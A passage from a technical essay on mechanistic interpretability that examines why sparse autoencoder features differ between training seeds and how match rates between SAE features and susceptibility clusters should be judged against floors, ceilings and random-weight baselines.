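|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
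| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of *k*. This extra constraint improves stability but somewhat reduces accuracy. Within the TopK family, allowing more active features improves reconstruction but makes more features unstable, perhaps because it leaves more ways to divide up the same vector. JumpReLU partly avoids this tradeoff. With 93 active features, it explains as much variance as TopK with 80 but has a third as many unstable features.

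Small differences in these percentages may not mean much, because another table in the same paper gives 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable for what appears to be the same TopK setting.

Stability also varies between layers and models. On GPT-2, 22% of the features were unstable at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10. On Gemma-2 2B, 0.5% were unstable at layer 18. Dictionary size had no consistent effect. Increasing it from 16,384 to 65,536 features lowered the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Under the best-match rule, each feature has more candidates in a larger dictionary, which may offset some of the decline in overlap that Paulo and Belrose found with one-to-one matching.

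Longer training helps only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues varied training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. A shortage of data can therefore explain much of the disagreement between briefly trained SAEs, but probably not all. The plateau doesn't show whether the remaining features differ because there are several best solutions or because each run gets stuck in a different imperfect one.

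### What unstable features contribute

Unstable features play a smaller role in the SAE than their number suggests because they are active less often. An unstable feature is active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for a stable one. With about 1,600 unstable and 8,550 stable features in the dictionary, an average token activates about 3 unstable and 38 stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of stable and unstable features by masking them, which means setting their activations to zero. They masked four unstable features for every stable one, so that the total activation removed was roughly equal. They then measured how much of the variance the SAE still explained. They also inserted the altered reconstruction into GPT-2 and measured its error in predicting the next token. Masking unstable features changed both measures only slightly, while masking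 a quarter as many stable features worsened them much more.

A second experiment suggests that unstable features don't result only from the starting weights. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. An SAE built from the features that reappeared least often did much worse, even compared with one that started from random weights and had the same further training.

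However, the further training also moved some of the reliable features towards directions that rarely reappear. It would have been unlikely to do so if those directions had no value for reconstruction.

### A subspace that returns without its features

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable features often describe the same region of the activation space in different ways. The plane above is the simplest case, and the directions can differ much more in higher dimensions. The sum of *r* perpendicular unit vectors has a cosine of 1/√r with each of them, which is 0.58 for three vectors and 0.32 for ten. Two SAEs could therefore span exactly the same subspace and have no matches at a threshold of 0.7.

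This could also be why Li's weighted sums rarely helped. If the second SAE uses different axes, matching a feature's contribution may require a different mix of the second SAE's features from one token to the next, so no fixed set of weights would work.

To test for a shared subspace, Gerasimov and colleagues first measured how many dimensions the unstable directions fill. The effective rank is

effective rank = exp(−Σ sₖ ln sₖ)

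where sₖ is the *k*th singular value of the set of directions, divided by the sum of all singular values. Directions spread equally over ten dimensions have an effective rank of 10. For equally large samples, the effective rank was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable features and 80–81% for stable ones. The unstable features are thus more concentrated, but they still fill about 450 to 500 dimensions, which is a long way from a plane.

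They then took the main dimensions of the unstable features under one seed and measured how much of another seed's unstable directions lay within them. These dimensions contained nearly as much as the second seed's own main dimensions did. This close agreement is better evidence than the large overlap alone, because even a random subspace with 500 of the 768 dimensions would contain 65% of the squared length of a typical direction.

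As a separate check, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions alone. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.73 for features that never reappeared and 0.67 for those that reappeared at most 10% of the time. Calling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2 or less. The classifier worked almost as well on another seed, so unstable features tend to lie in the same part of the space each time. The model may represent particular concepts there, but the region may also reflect the uneven spread of the activations, which Gerasimov and colleagues mention as a possible source.

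### A synthetic test with known features

To check that a shared subspace can produce unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. The directions of 80 features were spread across the whole space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data vector was the sum of eight randomly chosen features, all with strength 1. The spark condition fails here because any feature in the plane is a weighted sum of two others in it.

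TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly, with reappearance probabilities near 1. The features for the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true features much less closely. The same contrast appeared with other numbers of active features and other subspace dimensions.

Different choices of direction within the plane cannot alone explain a figure as low as 0.25. A direction in a plane is within 45 degrees of about a quarter of the others. If another SAE had 20 directions in the plane at random angles, the chance that at least one would match is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. Many of the learned directions therefore probably point partly out of the plane, perhaps because they include pieces of ordinary features. This would fit another result of the test, that subspaces from different seeds overlapped clearly more than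 random ones.

The true features can still be found in what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Suppose a data vector h contains exactly one feature g from the plane. The SAE gets the ordinary features right but adds an unstable feature ĝ instead of g, which gives the reconstruction ĥ. Then

h − ĥ + ĝ ≈ g

Gerasimov and colleagues calculated this for all vectors with one active unstable feature and clustered the results with k-means. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the unstable decoder directions they replaced. Clustering therefore found parts that the SAE had missed, although it required the number of parts as an input. Retraining the encoder with the new directions fixed did not improve reconstruction.

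Gerasimov and colleagues note that this test demonstrates a mechanism that can make features unstable, but doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. They also note that which features count as stable or unstable depends on the two cutoffs, and that the pooled SAE needed features from several runs to reconstruct well, so a single run may not do as well.

### Concepts on curves and surfaces

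In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why some regions have no preferred directions. Many concepts, such as temperature, colour or the year, take continuous values, and a model may represent them along a curve or surface, called a manifold. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the days of the week lie on a loop. Moving an activation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's output gradually, so the curve affects what the model does.

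An SAE can represent such a curve with a few directions that together span it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. Neither solution is unique, since the spanning directions can be rotated and the stretches can be shifted along the curve. Bhalla and colleagues argue that SAEs trained with different seeds may therefore learn different but equally valid features.

Suppose an SAE divides a circle into *n* equal arcs with one feature each, and an SAE trained from another seed does the same with its arcs shifted by half an arc. The cosine between neighbouring features from the two SAEs is cos(180°/n), which is 0.71 for four features and 0.92 for eight. But each feature shares only half its arc with each neighbour, so their Jaccard overlap is one third. With eight features, comparing directions would give a perfect match rate, while comparing activations would give no close matches.

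In a synthetic test, Bhalla and colleagues combined 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. TopK SAEs with 512 features represented the shapes most compactly when about four features were active at a time. When fewer were active, the shapes broke up across unrelated features, and when more were, many redundant features were active at each point.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and these also spread each curve over more features than the curve has dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post on the same work, gives an example in which one feature covers cold weather and another extreme heat, at opposite ends of a curve for temperature.

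If this explanation is right, researchers should compare groups of features instead of single ones, but the groups are hard to find. Bhalla and colleagues took three features each for colours, days and temperature and tested which similarity measures would group them correctly. Cosine similarity between decoder vectors and correlation between activations both failed. Measures of whether features tend to activate together or exclude each other worked better, though nine features are a small test. They also call grouping after training a workaround, because many features respond to several things.

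It is also unclear how much of the difference between seeds this explains. Many unstable features respond to word fragments, which don't obviously lie on a continuous scale like temperature or years. One could test the explanation directly by identifying groups of features under several seeds and checking whether the groups cover the same curves even when their individual features don't match.

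## What a match rate should be compared with

Published match rates count single items, though groups of features may prove a better unit of comparison. A rate like 50.8% is hard to judge alone. It would be impressive if the same rule matched 5% of arbitrary token groups and 60% of clusters from a repeated run, but disappointing if it matched 45% and 95%. Gordon and colleagues report neither figure for their 510 clusters.

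### Floors for the 50.8%

A floor is the rate that a rule produces for groups that lack the property of interest. Gordon and colleagues do give a baseline for each matched feature, but it serves a different purpose. They take a feature that the search has already chosen and test it on tokens from other clusters. A floor requires repeating the whole search, through all 98,304 features, for a new set of groups. The susceptibility study includes none of these:

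| Groups to match instead | How to build them | What a high rate would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled clusters | Keep the 510 cluster sizes but assign tokens at random | The rule finds matches where there is no pattern |
| Groups of identical tokens | Replace each cluster's tokens with the same tokens from random contexts | The identity of the token explains most matches |
| k-means clusters | Cluster Pythia-70M's activation vectors for the same text | Ordinary clusters of activations match just as well |

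Shuffled clusters would almost certainly have a match rate of zero. A feature passes on at most about 10% of random tokens, so even among 50 million pairs of a cluster and a feature, it is very unlikely that any would pass on 24 of 30 tokens. A rate of zero would confirm that the rule doesn't find matches in noise, but almost any clusters of similar tokens would have a higher rate.

Comparing the match rate for clusters with the rate for groups of identical tokens is a harder test. For the cluster of opening brackets after function names, the group would contain opening brackets from anywhere in the sample. If an SAE feature matches this group too, the cluster's match shows only that the SAE has a feature for brackets. The match rate for these groups could be high, because most of the matches for fixed phrases may depend only on the token.

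The results for individual clusters would be more informative than the two overall rates. In this invented example, each cluster has one group of identical tokens as its control:

| | Token group matches | Token group doesn't match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster matches | 200 | 59 | 259 |
| Cluster doesn't match | 40 | 211 | 251 |
| Total | 240 | 270 | 510 |

The clusters' match rate of 50.8% is barely above the floor of 47.1%, which suggests that the clusters add almost nothing. But 59 clusters match a feature when their control doesn't. Context matters in those cases, and they would be the best evidence that the two methods agree on more than token identity.

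K-means may find real patterns, so its match rate is not strictly a floor. SAEs learn from activation vectors, so clusters of the same vectors might match SAE features more often than the susceptibility clusters do. If the k-means rate were 70%, a rate of 50.8% would not indicate an especially close relation between susceptibility clustering and SAEs. The susceptibility clusters would not therefore be wrong, since they could capture something that activations don't. A k-means rate of 20% would greatly strengthen the claim that the two methods "recover similar structure".

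### K-means and PCA as reference methods

Informal tests suggest that k-means describes activations nearly as well as some SAEs. On layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, two of the three layers that Gordon and colleagues searched, k-means explained 72–87% of the variance with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters. Better SAEs explain over 90%, but they use many active features per token, while k-means uses one cluster. In a tentative run on random data, k-means explained 70–85%. If that figure is right, k-means can explain most of the variance even when the data have no clusters.

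These results don't provide a match rate, because two methods can reconstruct the same vectors equally well from entirely different parts, as the two pairs of axes for one plane did. Calculating a match rate would still require pairing the k-means clusters with SAE features.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) ran k-means and SAEs side by side on a much larger scale, but they too compared only the sizes of the parts. They used two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron, which turn a whole text into one vector. They propose that each vector is a sparse sum of features from a fixed "atomic" set. If so, a small SAE should learn the most common atomic features, and a larger one should keep those and add rarer ones.

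Peng and colleagues trained SAEs and k-means on the same set of about 90 million vectors, using 512 to 131,072 features or clusters. As the number of clusters grew, k-means was left with only small ones. The larger SAEs had about as many common features as the smaller ones, plus a long tail of rare features. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because k-means puts each text in exactly one cluster, so with 131,072 clusters the average one must contain less than 0.001% of the texts. An SAE can have a common feature and a rare one active on the same text. Peng and colleagues treat the size distributions as descriptive evidence that fits their theory, not as proof.

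A fair comparison with k-means would need clusters of similar size to the susceptibility clusters. Gordon and colleagues count a cluster as matched if one feature is active on most of it, which is more likely when the cluster is small and uniform. Dividing the activations into thousands of tiny clusters could therefore raise the match rate without making the methods' results any more similar. For 780,000 tokens, about 800 k-means clusters would have the same average size as the 510 susceptibility clusters. The k-means number is higher because k-means assigns every token to a cluster, while the susceptibility clusters leave some out.

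Peng and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) as a baseline for their match rates. PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features at a cosine threshold of 0.7, while PCA directions from the same collections matched in at most 15% of cases, with a median of 1%. The SAE matches were also mostly unambiguous. When they counted only pairs in which neither feature had another match above the threshold, the range was still 25–57%.

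However, PCA is a weak baseline. If the data vary almost equally along two directions, a small change in the text can rotate both PCA axes within their plane, so the axes may fail to match even when the collections are very similar. The PCA dictionaries also had only 3,072 or 4,096 directions, compared with 16,384 for the SAEs. SAEs trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the data, like those Li used as a control for ablations, would better test how much that covariance contributes to the match rate.

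### Ceilings from repeated runs

A ceiling is the match rate between two runs of one method under the same rule. Peng and colleagues measured it for three sizes of SAE on the Gemini embeddings by changing only the seed. They also changed the number of active features per text, and counted how many features had a match in every larger SAE:

| Features per SAE | New seed | More active features | Match in every larger SAE |
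|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 76.0% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 50.3% | 48.5% |

In the largest of these SAEs, only 54.5% of features match between two seeds at the same setting, and half match after the number of active features doubles from 64 to 128. Most of the disagreement after doubling is therefore no more than a new seed alone would produce. Without the column for a new seed, this SAE would seem to be the most sensitive to other changes.

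The largest of the three SAEs has the lowest rate in the last column, but the highest once each rate is divided by its ceiling, the match rate between seeds. The shares of features with a match in every larger SAE are then 64%, 83% and 89% of their ceilings. This comparison somewhat favours the largest SAE, because its features needed matches in only two larger SAEs, while those of the smallest needed matches in eight. Each ceiling also comes from a single pair of seeds.

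Some match rates between models are almost impossible to interpret without a ceiling, the match rate between two SAEs trained on the same model. Between the Gemini and Nemotron SAEs with 131,072 features, Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 pairs of features, or 8% of each dictionary, with an activation correlation of at least 0.7. The rate may be low because the models represent texts very differently, or because SAEs of this size vary a lot between seeds. Comparing the Gemini SAE with a second one of the same size, trained from a different seed, would help to separate the two explanations.

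For the susceptibility clusters, one could repeat the sampling of weights and the clustering, then treat each new cluster as a feature that is active on its own tokens. An old cluster would match if at least 24 of 30 sampled tokens fell into one new cluster. Suppose that 408 of the 510 clusters, or 80%, matched in this way, and that groups of identical tokens had a match rate of 30% with the SAEs. Both numbers are invented. The observed rate would then be about two fifths of the way from the floor to the ceiling:

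(rate − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (50.8 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.42

With a hypothetical floor of 5% and ceiling of 60%, a match rate of 50.8% would be 0.83 of the way from floor to ceiling. So the same 50.8% could be a modest result or close to the best one could expect, depending on the floor and ceiling.

The formula gives only a rough ceiling, because a cluster that fails to reappear can still match an SAE feature. Reporting the match rate separately for clusters that reappear and clusters that don't would be more informative. In the invented example, 240 of the 408 reproducible clusters might match a feature (59%), compared with 19 of the other 102 (19%). The low overall rate would then come partly from clusters that the method doesn't find reliably.

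The match rate with SAEs needs its own ceiling, since a cluster may match a feature under one SAE seed and have no match under another. To estimate that ceiling, one could retrain the SAEs with a different seed and count how many of the 510 clusters still match. Existing figures for SAE seeds, such as the 42% on Pythia-160M, can't serve as this ceiling because they come from a matching rule based on cosine similarity.

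The repeat that takes the least work redraws only the 30 contexts from each cluster. It would show how much of the disagreement comes from the test itself. A feature whose true activation frequency is exactly 80% passes 61% of the time, so two independent samples would give the same result only about 52% of the time.

### A network with random weights

SAEs trained on an untrained network can still learn matching features, because the network's architecture and input text are not random. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs from different seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same settings as for the trained GPT-2. They call the test a dead-salmon baseline, after a brain-imaging demonstration in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead salmon.

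Over a wide range of the cosine thresholds tested, the SAEs on the trained network kept a large share of stable features. On the random network, the stable share fell sharply and most features were unstable.

Testing a range of thresholds is important because any two dictionaries agree if the threshold is low enough, and almost none agree if it is close to 1. At either extreme, a trained network would look no different from a random one. A gap between the two that persists across many thresholds can't be an artifact of choosing 0.7.

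This is good evidence that much of the agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds depends on what GPT-2 has learned, but it is less clear which learned property matters. Training changes how unevenly the activation vectors are spread, which can by itself make dictionaries more similar. A control using random vectors with the same covariance as the trained network's activations would separate this effect from those of other learned structure.

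The same idea could be applied to the 50.8% match rate by keeping the 510 clusters and training new SAEs on a Pythia-70M with random weights. Pythia-14M, which produced the clusters, would have to keep its trained weights. Gordon and colleagues expect a network's response to a pattern to be near zero before the network has learned it, so randomising Pythia-14M too might leave no clusters to match.

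Some matches would probably remain, because SAEs on random networks can still have features for single words. The cluster for "States" after "United" could match such a feature. The cluster of "True" and "False" as answers to maths problems would be a better test, since a random network is unlikely to represent the two words similarly. If that cluster lost its match while the fixed phrases kept theirs, the original 50.8% would reflect both learned patterns and simple token recognition.

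### Counting clusters, features or tokens

The 50.8% is the share of clusters that matched, 259 of 510. Each matched cluster is paired with one feature, so the matches involve at most 259 of the 98,304 features, or 0.26%. Even if every cluster matched a different feature, the figure would be only 0.52%. The number of clusters sets this limit, so the low percentage does not show whether susceptibilities miss the other features.

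The reverse rate needs its own test. For each SAE feature, the test would find the tokens in the sample on which the feature is strongly active and check whether most of them fall into one cluster. Several features could then match the same cluster, as separate features for "will" and "must" naturally would if there were one cluster of modal verbs. The test should skip features active on only a few tokens in the sample. It should also count similar features in neighbouring layers as one, because the three SAEs may represent the same pattern three times.

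A rate over tokens would also be different. About 36% of the 780,000 tokens are in no cluster, so the match rate doesn't cover them. Many of them come from the dense region that the algorithm sets aside, and SAE features are active there too.

The 50.8% also gives every cluster the same weight, whatever its size. One cluster with 7,071 tokens, mostly prepositions, has no matching feature, while another with only 60 tokens, all dashes, does have one. Gordon and colleagues don't report the average size of the matched clusters, but it could change the picture considerably:

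| Average size of matched clusters (first and last rows invented) | Share of clustered tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 31% | 20% |
| 976, the same as for all clusters | 51% | 32% |
| 1,300 | 68% | 43% |

These shares are slightly generous, since a matching feature may be inactive on up to a fifth of the sampled tokens.

Weighting features by how often they activate would usually raise the match rate between SAEs, because common features match more often. Peng and colleagues compared features that had a match in every larger SAE with features that didn't. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 features, the feature from the first group was more common in 80–92% of random pairs. It is unknown whether larger susceptibility clusters also match more often.

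Whether to count clusters or tokens depends on the question. Counting clusters suits a study of how many kinds of pattern two methods share, while counting tokens is better for finding out how much of a text both methods can describe.

### How precise the 50.8% is

If the 510 clusters were independent random draws from a larger population of clusters, the 95% interval would be

50.8% ± 1.96 × √(0.508 × 0.492 / 510) = 50.8% ± 4.3 points

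The true rate would then probably lie between 46% and 55%. But related clusters may match or fail together. Clusters C55, C59 and C112, for example, all contain the word "and" in lists or after commas, and all match feature 1172 in layer 2. If clusters generally came in pairs with the same result, there would be only 255 independent results, and the margin of error would grow to about 6 points.

The interval also doesn't account for the choice of matching rule, which could matter much more. For one pair of SAEs in the study by Ghosh and colleagues, raising the cosine threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the match rate from 73% to 18%. Nobody has published how the 50.8% would change if the rule required an activation frequency of 70% or 90% instead of 80%. The mix of text in the sample could also change the rate.

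### What a missing match can mean

The 251 clusters without a match are not 251 patterns that the SAEs failed to learn. There are several other explanations, and each calls for a different check:

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The SAEs have no feature for the pattern | Try larger SAEs and other seeds, and test whether a simple classifier can detect the pattern in the activations |
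| Several features share the pattern | Let a small set of features cover the cluster together |
| The feature is in another layer | Search all layers instead of layers 2 to 4 |
| The best feature falls just short of 80% | Publish the best frequency for every cluster and retest on new contexts |
| The clustering method created the group | Repeat the weight sampling and clustering with new seeds |

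If the classifier can detect the pattern in Pythia-70M's activations but no SAE feature can, the SAE has missed something the model represents. If the classifier fails too, Pythia-70M may not represent the pattern in a way an SAE could capture.

Peng and colleagues give a clear example of a split feature. They looked for the SAE feature that best identified words beginning with "a" in the Gemini embeddings, and measured how often it was active on words with four particular beginnings:

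| Features in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% | 96% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% | 49% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% | 97% |

If the rule required 80%, a cluster with equal numbers of these words would have a match in the smallest and largest SAEs but not in the middle one. The middle SAE still captures the pattern, but through separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", whose directions combine the general direction for "a" with a more specific one. Peng and colleagues argue that an SAE with limited room learns such combinations because they take fewer features, while a larger SAE has room for both the general feature and the specific ones.

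The dip in the middle disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active features per text as the largest one. A match can therefore be missing because of one SAE setting, even if the model and a different SAE both represent the pattern. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their theory on a language model's internal activations, which Gordon and colleagues used, so splitting may proceed differently in those activations.

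Clusters created by the method can raise or lower the match rate. An accidental grouping would usually lack a matching feature, which lowers the rate. But if the algorithm splits one pattern into three clusters, as it may have done with "and", a single shared pattern counts as three matches, which can raise the rate. The order of the search may also influence where one cluster ends and another begins, because the algorithm removes each cluster before looking for the next. Gordon and colleagues say their results are robust to reasonable changes in the settings, but they don't give a match rate between repeated runs.

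### What a study should report

- The complete matching rule, including every cutoff and the number of candidates searched
- The match rate at several thresholds, and the best score for each item, whether or not it has a match
- A floor from groups of identical tokens, and the rate for k-means clusters of similar size
- A ceiling from repeated runs of each method under the same rule
- The rate for a version of the model with random weights
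- Rates in both directions, with the number of different items that appear in the matches
- The share of tokens in matched items, and the share that the method leaves out
- Separate rates for single-token patterns and for patterns that cover several tokens
- The sampling error and the variation between repeated runs
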